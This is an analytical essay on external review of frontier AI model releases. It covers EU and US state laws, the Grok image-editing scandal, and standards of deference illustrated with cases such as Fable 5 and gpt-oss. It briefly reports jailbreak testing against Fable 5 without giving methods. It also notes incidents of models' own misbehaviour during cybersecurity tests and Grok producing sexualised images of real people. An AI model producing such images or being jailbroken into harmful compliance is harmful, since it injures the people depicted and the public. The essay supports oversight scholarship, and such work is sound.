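A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5. But the EU's procedure will be slower, which could matter if criminals are already using a jailbreak.

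The duties on developers have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Since then, no restriction or recall of a model under the Act appears to have become public. Four months is too short a time to conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to act. Companies may also change a model during informal talks, which outsiders might not hear about.

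California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company commits in its framework to an outside test for biological risks before every major release, skipping that test breaks the law even if the model is harmless. A company that never made the commitment can legally release a more dangerous model without the test.

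This makes voluntary promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text appears to let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish its justification weeks later. The justification would still be public, and the company could be penalized if it were false.

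New York forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of its share of the office's costs.

Spangler reported that Hochul has suggested the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The new office can write rules to implement the Act, which mentions further reporting and publication duties as examples. A rule about how a model must work would go well beyond those examples, and a developer would have a good argument that the state needed a new law to impose it.

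### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule based on one, or a court ruling, so the executive order cannot do so by itself.

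Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the federal administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. As of late November, the state's RAISE Act was still due to take effect on January 1 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard for reporting safety incidents, but adds that majorities in Congress now promise federal legislation.

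The contents of that legislation matter more than whether it pre-empts state law. A federal law that replaced the state rules with compulsory testing could give outsiders more information, while one that only cancelled the state rules would leave just the voluntary federal framework.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. It would therefore have been little help in checking how the Pentagon used Claude.

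### Grok's image editing

Most of these rules are too new to have been tested publicly. The misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows what regulators can do when they examine a release only after people have been harmed. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs posted there. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, some did this with pictures of children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

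xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025 its video generator had a "spicy" setting, and a reporter at The Verge found that it produced topless footage of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. An outside tester with access to the editing feature could have tried the obvious requests in an afternoon.

Several authorities responded in January 2026, using laws written for online platforms, sexual images or consumer protection:

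| Authority | Action | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 10 and 11 | Cutting off access within the country |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and a request to a court to block the service |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on January 14 and demanded two days later that xAI stop | Lawsuits and penalties |
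| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X on January 26 | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and urgent interim measures |

X made concessions before any of these investigations reached a decision. On January 9 it limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which made misuse more expensive but did not prevent it. On January 14 it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters found that the separate Grok app could still make such edits. Malaysia lifted its block later that month, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on February 1.

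The two national blocks were the quickest measures but also the crudest, since they cut off people using Grok for ordinary purposes too. Ofcom and the Commission could impose larger penalties but needed much more time. The Commission's previous case against X, on other matters, took two years and ended in a €120 million fine. Ofcom also faced a gap in the law it enforces, which covered X as a place where users share content but did not clearly cover pictures people made in the separate app.

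X could change Grok within days because it was an online service, but victims could not withdraw the images already in circulation. Review after release was also fast because millions of people could see the misuse. If someone had quietly used a model to plan an attack, regulators would have had no public replies to examine.

The three AI laws would probably not have stopped the launch. The images did not meet California's or New York's definition of catastrophic risk. Under the EU's code, every signatory must assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code leaves much of that search to them. An evaluator hired to test for bioweapons would have had no reason to check whether Grok would generate bikini images.

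### Proposals for compulsory federal vetting

Several people and groups want the US government to examine models before release, whether or not the developer agrees. One such plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

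The plan would still change a lot. A developer could no longer refuse testing or choose a sympathetic evaluator. A deadline would also protect companies from indefinite delay, which the voluntary framework does not clearly do. If officials found a serious danger, the company released the model anyway and an attack followed, its executives would struggle to defend the decision in court.

The deadline is the main weakness, because a slow or underfunded evaluator lets every model through. If six developers each released a major model about every 110 days, CAISI would receive a new one roughly every 18 days. If each review took 30 days, it would usually have one or two under way. A well-staffed laboratory with steadier leadership than CAISI has had may be able to manage that. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns about undefined terms. Four years after Congress passed a law on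 reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, arguing that models should have to pass a substantive evaluation before they reach the public, under standards that the government sets and enforces. It cites developers that have weakened their safety commitments over the past year. The proposal is a reasonable response to laws such as SB 53, which require a company to follow its own framework but let the company rewrite it.

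Leaders of the companies have also proposed regulators. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to a Lawfare podcast, Amodei prefers something like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Altman has suggested an approach closer to nuclear governance. These comparisons imply different degrees of independence. The aviation agency must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, whereas brokers pay for FINRA and help to govern it.

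Opponents' first objection to compulsory vetting is that the president may lack the authority to require it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) and a discussion between Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) both raise this doubt, as Just Security did about licensing. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a statute. Ball and Frazier propose voluntary testing by CAISI instead of compulsory vetting.

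The practical objections to federal approval would remain even with a statute. An official will take the blame for approving a model that later causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost when an official holds back a safe one, so a reviewer with a veto may become too cautious. Large developers can also afford a long approval process more easily than their smaller competitors. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies to federal approval too, because a test that lasts a few weeks may miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model.

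These objections apply most strongly to a veto over every release, and much less to a requirement that developers let CAISI test a model and wait a fixed time for the result. This is particularly true for open weights, because a delay of a few weeks does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can reverse.

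## How the cases compare and how far reviewers should defer to developers

Compulsory testing by CAISI would join a collection of arrangements that already differ in almost every respect. The eight cases compare as follows:

| Case | Reviewer | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer saw | Before or after release | Power to stop it | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's boards | A joint board with Microsoft, later a committee of directors | OpenAI and Microsoft, later OpenAI's own board | What executives reported | Before, except in India | Yes | Almost nothing |
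| gpt-oss | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | OpenAI | A draft paper, training details and test transcripts; SecureBio also tested the model | Before | No | METR's account, and OpenAI's replies to some recommendations |
| Anthropic's risk reports | METR and SecureBio | Anthropic | The reports and some unpublished evidence; internal systems from October 2026 | Mostly after | No | Full reviews, with minor edits |
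| Fable 5 | AISI and other testers, then the Commerce Department | Anthropic, then the government | The model with its safeguards, then Amazon's findings | Both | Only the Commerce Department | AISI's interim results, but no findings by US agencies |
| GPT-5.6 | CAISI and other US agencies | The government | The model, with help from OpenAI's staff | Before the public launch | Not formally | That tests took place, but not the results |
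| Claude at the Pentagon | Two federal courts | Federal law | The court record | After | They could lift the penalties on Anthropic | Full opinions |
| Export licences | US and Chinese officials | Their governments | Computation or size, recipient and destination | Before | Yes | The rules, but no decision on a licence |
| EU and state law | The EU's AI Office, and officials in California and New York | Legislators | A full model report in the EU, mostly public documents in the states | At launch or later | Only in the EU, after launch | Mostly summaries |

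In the Pentagon case, the courts reviewed how the government treated Anthropic after the company refused a contract term, not a decision to release a model. The entries on export licences describe rules that have not been put into practice, because no developer had to apply for a licence under the American rule and China has not finished its own rule.

Reviewers with the power to stop a release mostly knew less about the model than reviewers without that power. METR can now read many of Anthropic's internal records but cannot delay a launch, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline after hearing about one company's findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release and has a right to the records, but its members are OpenAI's own directors. Among outsiders, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having both the power and the access, though it may not see the developer's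 argument until launch day.

This has a lot to do with who picks the reviewer. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever controls access to a model has a de facto veto over examining it. A developer has little reason to give that access to someone who could block its product. Apart from Microsoft, the outsiders developers invited could only advise, and those with real power got it from a state.

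Anthropic has slightly reduced its managers' control over the choice of reviewers. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The trust is still part of the company's governance, but it is more separate from the people whose work the reviewers examine.

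The public learned most from reviewers who had no power to block a release. METR explained where it disagreed with Anthropic, and AISI's results appeared in Fable 5's system card. American officials had far more influence over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 but published no findings about either. Judges are the exception among reviewers with power, because they must give reasons that a higher court can check.

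No outside reviewer in these eight prominent cases published a reasoned judgment on whether a model's benefits justified its risks. Most reviewers had a narrower assignment, and nobody had settled what question a reviewer of the whole decision should answer. The cases can't establish how external review usually works, since a review that led a company to fix something might leave no public trace.

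### Three standards of review

A reviewer can hold a release decision to any of these standards:

- **Compliance:** Did the developer follow its own safety framework?
- **Reasonableness:** Could a careful developer have made this decision on the evidence available at the time?
- **Fresh judgment:** Would the reviewer, weighing the same evidence, release the model?

Suppose a developer estimates that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious attack, and its framework accepts anything below 1 in 500. A reviewer who checks compliance approves the release if the developer made the estimate using the method it had promised. A reviewer who checks reasonableness also asks whether the evidence supports the estimate and whether the limit is defensible. A reviewer who makes their own judgment might put the risk at 1 in 300, or might accept the developer's estimate but insist on a limit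 of 1 in 10,000. The disagreement over the limit is about values, so further testing would not resolve it.

### How courts review directors and agencies

Courts have long reviewed decisions by people who know more about the subject than judges do. Under the business judgment rule, which Delaware's courts have developed in most detail, judges presume that a company's directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A judge will not consider whether a disastrous investment was wise unless the shareholder suing over it rebuts that presumption.

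Directors still have to follow a proper process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent. They had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute presentation, without studying the agreement. The court ruled against them even though the sale price was well above the market price. The presumption also no longer applies when the directors who approve a deal have a personal stake in it. They may then have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

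Courts that review American agencies use something like all three standards, depending on the question. The Supreme Court held in a 1954 immigration case that an agency must follow its own regulations while they are in force, which resembles a compliance review. Judges decide the meaning of a statute afresh, and since 2024 they no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous.

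When courts review an agency's policy choices, they usually ask whether the agency acted reasonably. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had decided that automatic belts would do little good because people could detach them, but it never explained why it did not just require airbags. The court ruled that the agency had to consider this obvious alternative and give its reasons, but it did not rule that airbags were the right policy.

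That approach would suit a release decision well because the reviewer would not need to know the model better than its developer does. The reviewer could ask whether the developer had considered a delay, a smaller group of users or stronger safeguards, and why it had rejected them.

### Where the legal comparison fails

The business judgment rule makes sense because the people who bear the loss have some control over the people who make the decision. Shareholders elect directors, can sell their shares and can spread their money across many companies. They also share in the profits, so they want directors to take risks. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack has none of these options and no share in the developer's profits.

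If a release would earn a company $5 billion but carries a 1% chance of an attack that costs the public $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion, twice the profit. But if lawsuits and lost business could cost the company at most $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Directors who faithfully serve their shareholders would then release the model, and a court applying the business judgment rule would probably uphold their decision.

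The rule protects directors against claims that they harmed their own company. It was never a general licence to endanger other people. A stranger injured by the company's product can sue for negligence, and the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, without presuming that it did.

A Delaware case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell illustrates the difference. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead because the board had allegedly set up no system for monitoring food safety. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak, but this lawsuit concerned the damage to the company.

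From the public's point of view, executives who profit from a launch are also much like directors with a personal stake in a deal, and corporate law gives such directors less deference than disinterested ones. OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California require its directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. That changes whose interests the directors should consider, but the public still has no part in choosing the directors.

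The comparison with agencies has a different weakness. An agency gets its authority from legislators, while a developer's authority over a release comes only from owning the model. An agency also usually has to publish proposals, answer comments and explain its decision in a record that a court can read. Judges defer to agencies partly because of these procedures, and a developer that wants similar trust could adopt some of them, starting with written reasons for its decisions.

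### Checking a company against its own framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how the compliance standard could work in practice. They distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, in which reviewers judge whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the risk.

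Someone first has to turn each promise into controls that a reviewer can check. If a company promises that its safety case will stay accurate after a release, the controls might be two named employees who monitor the case, a quarterly review of its threat model and a meeting after each launch. The reviewer then tests a sample of these controls and marks each one as implemented or not.

What a reviewer can find out depends on the sources available. Organisation charts and board minutes describe what a company intends to do, and process documents describe its procedures. To learn whether staff follow those procedures, the reviewer needs interviews, messages or a chance to watch the work. With access to models and system logs, the reviewer can test the company's claims directly. A reviewer with only organisation charts would have seen that OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board, but not that Microsoft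 had started its test in India without the board's approval.

No single type of firm is ideal for compliance reviews. The large accounting firms know how to run them but have little experience with frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience running such reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the two. They also warn that a developer's employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation, and recommend private interviews.

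Vague commitments are a bigger problem for external review than a lack of expertise. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment it can meet without consulting anyone. Developers can fix this by stating in advance which circumstances require a consultation.

A company can also deal with a breach by loosening the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It had a fair reason for the extension, since a tight deadline encourages rushed testing, and it judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. But after the change, a compliance reviewer would have had no objection to a six-month gap between tests.

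Even the most thorough version of this review would give outsiders little influence over a launch. The company could promise to delay some releases until it complied in key areas, but it would choose those areas and could decide which findings to accept. The review would be annual. A review before each major release would be better timed, but Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist one because it could delay the launch.

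Compliance reviews can also make developers less likely to hurry, because several of them judge acceptable risk partly by what their competitors do. If a credible reviewer confirms that one developer keeps its safety promises, the others have less reason to assume it is breaking them.

### A board that forms its own view

A reviewer who judges a release afresh needs an independent view of its value. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a board that would form such views. At the time, some developers shared their models openly, while Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest ones. The proposal was based on the view that developers should not each set release policy alone, because one careless company could harm everybody and each would have to learn the same lessons on its own.

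The procedure resembles the review of a scientific paper. A developer announces which models are available for study. A researcher then submits a two- or three-page proposal stating the purpose, the type of access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three board members assess it, one of them from the developer, and the board recommends approval, rejection or deferral. The developer makes the final decision, but if it departs from the recommendation, the wider research community finds out.

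Board members would judge each request on its merits, considering the particular researcher, purpose, model and form of access, rather than start from the developer's view and ask whether it was defensible. General norms would emerge from many such decisions, much as case law does.

Liang and colleagues limited their proposal to research access and expressly excluded commercial products, so their board would not have reviewed the public launch of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The design fits trusted access much better, because that also involves deciding which applicant gets what. A similar board that included officials could have assessed each organisation Anthropic wanted to add to Project Glasswing. Anthropic and the government would then at least have shared a record of which partners they had agreed on.

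For a public launch, the most useful part of the proposal is the rule about departing from the board's recommendation, which leaves the developer free to act but makes it overrule an independent body in public. Executives who did so would struggle to defend the decision if an attack followed. The rule works only if the developer cannot keep the recommendation confidential and the board does not depend on that developer for its survival. The proposal partly addresses this by warning that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, though a board that excluded them might lose touch with reality.

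### Fable 5 under each standard

Anthropic published a great deal about Fable 5, so an outsider can apply all three standards to its release. They lead to different verdicts.

On the public record, the release probably complied with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reported in the system card that it had applied the protections it planned for models that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It found that the model had not reached the next threshold, which concerns entirely new weapons. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which later worried the government. A compliance reviewer would confirm that the tests had taken place, that the Responsible Scaling Officer had made the determination and that Anthropic had published its analysis.

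On May 26, two weeks before the release, Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy that anyone can check. But a compliance reviewer applies the policy in force at the time, and so would miss the important question of why the company changed the threshold shortly before releasing a model that came close to it.

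Reasonableness is a harder test, and the cyber safeguards are the best place to start. Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak had spent more than 1,000 hours looking without finding one. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with no harmful requests. But AISI had quickly made progress towards a universal jailbreak and was still working. A reviewer would want to know why Anthropic could not wait another week or two for AISI to finish, an alternative as obvious as airbags were in 1983.

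The judgment about biological weapons was closer. Anthropic called it "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The human trials supporting the judgment were small; in one, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The trials also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had not directly compared with the final one. However, Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so the public would not easily have been able to use the dangerous abilities even if Anthropic had misjudged the threshold.

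The decision was probably reasonable, mainly because Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours. The same evidence would not have justified publishing the weights.

A reviewer judging afresh could ignore the thresholds. They might start from Anthropic's own view that the model without safeguards could probably help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, and that a determined state had "a significant chance" of getting those abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The reviewer could also borrow a stricter standard from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect a month after the launch. It recommends that developers of models above the new-weapons threshold make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Fable 5 would have struggled to meet this standard, which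 Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting alone.

Theft is a poor reason to block this particular release, though, because the weights would have been on Anthropic's servers whether or not the public could use the model. The better objection is again about timing, since a short delay would have harmed customers little and let Anthropic find out how serious AISI's jailbreak was. A reviewer who gave more weight to the programmers and scientists waiting for the model could still have favored launching it on June 9.

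The US government in effect made a fresh judgment three days after the launch and decided against Anthropic. It could have done so earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the government among those that helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the release.

Reviewers should also judge the decision on what Anthropic knew on June 9, before Amazon's finding. In August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". The higher estimate is a reason to be more careful with the next release, but it doesn't make the June decision careless.

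### What speaks for deference

A developer's staff have trained the model, watched it fail and read its logs, while an outside reviewer may get only a few weeks with it. Reviewers therefore have good reason to accept the staff's measurements unless something looks wrong, but less reason to accept their conclusions. METR found several places where Anthropic had overstated its case, and Anderljung and colleagues note that developers can have an incentive not to look for certain problems. Knowing a model well also doesn't give developers special insight into how much risk other people should bear.

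Speed is a more practical concern. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model's release. At the current pace, developers would often release a model's successor before the review of the first model had ended. Delay can also do harm, for example to a hospital that could have used the model to find and repair a flaw.

But reviewers don't have to treat every release alike. Aviation regulators examine a change to an existing aircraft less closely than a new design, and developers could likewise release a minor model update after a quick check. Haste can be dangerous, though. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a certification process that was rushed because Boeing was competing for deliveries.

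Companies also fear leaks, with some reason. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's data. But companies in sensitive industries have ways to limit this risk, such as logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping documents in a guarded room and letting each reviewer see only part of the material. Anthropic already holds an outside security certification, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security. The risk of leaks therefore justifies controls on how reviewers see information, but rarely justifies refusing them access.

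The danger of political abuse is the best argument against giving officials a veto they don't have to explain. One federal court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and officials who can halt a product could use that power in the same way. This danger doesn't mean developers should decide alone, because published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make abuse harder to hide. Officials would also gain less from capturing a reviewer who can only publish an opinion. Anthropic drew the lesson about clear rules from the Fable 5 order, pointing out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak and asking for firm regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

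### What speaks for scrutiny

Companies have sometimes hidden known dangers of their products. Anderljung and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. No AI developer is known to have done anything comparable, and defenders of executive discretion can argue that a catastrophe would ruin the company responsible. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this concern influences developers. Even so, a company can lose no more than it is worth, and it may lose customers within days if a competitor launches first.

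Outside reviewers also have conflicts of interest. Enron's auditors failed to report the energy company's fraud partly because they were not independent of its managers, and any firm that reviews AI developers will want to keep its few large clients. A reviewer paid by the developer still has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than the developer's own. New York's approach is better because developers share the cost of its new AI office but cannot dismiss it.

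The most basic reason for scrutiny is that a release can harm third parties, who have no say in the decision. One reply is that caution harms third parties too. Fable 5's safeguards blocked legitimate biologists along with potential attackers, and an overly cautious reviewer would block more. This is a good reason to require reviewers to consider a release's benefits, which OpenAI did not ask METR to do for gpt-oss.

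Another reply is that courts can make developers pay for harm afterwards, which would give them a reason to be careful without advance review. Liability works tolerably well for moderate harms, but not for the cases that safety frameworks address, where the damage exceeds everything the company owns or nobody can trace an attack to a particular model.

Unpublished thresholds undermine deference more directly. A reviewer can respect a developer's judgment that a model is safe enough only if they know what the developer counted as safe enough. Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Developers have some good reasons not to publish a limit, but few of them apply to METR's compromise of showing it to outside reviewers before testing begins. If a developer refuses even this, reviewers have no basis for deferring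 to its judgment.

### Matching deference to the decision

The arguments for and against deference are strongest for different parts of a release decision, so a reviewer can defer more on some parts than on others. A developer's measurements deserve the most deference. Reviewers can rerun a few tests, look for signs of error and accept the rest. The reasonableness standard applies to whether those measurements meet a limit, provided that the developer disclosed the limit beforehand.

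Reviewers should defer little to developers on the limit itself, since it determines how much danger other people will face. Developers can supply evidence, but a publicly accountable body should set the limit. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, partly accepts this. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes obligations for frontier developers that include engaging outside evaluators and being accountable to the government.

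How far a reviewer should defer depends as much on the form of release as on the question under review. When a developer runs a model as a service, a reviewer can let a reasonable decision stand and publish any disagreement, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Liang and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, each starting only after outsiders have had time to study the model and it has met a safety standard. Under that approach, Anthropic could have given Fable 5 to a limited group while AISI finished its work.

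Developers cannot recall open weights after releasing them, and a licensed copy on a partner's servers may be almost as hard to recover. In these cases, a reviewer should make its own judgment before the release or transfer, with a fixed deadline so that nobody can block a model by failing to answer. Under this rule, OpenAI would have shown METR its biological threshold before testing gpt-oss and asked whether it should publish the weights at all. METR might well have agreed to publication, and OpenAI might have gone ahead even if METR had objected, but the public would have known METR's view before anyone could download the model.
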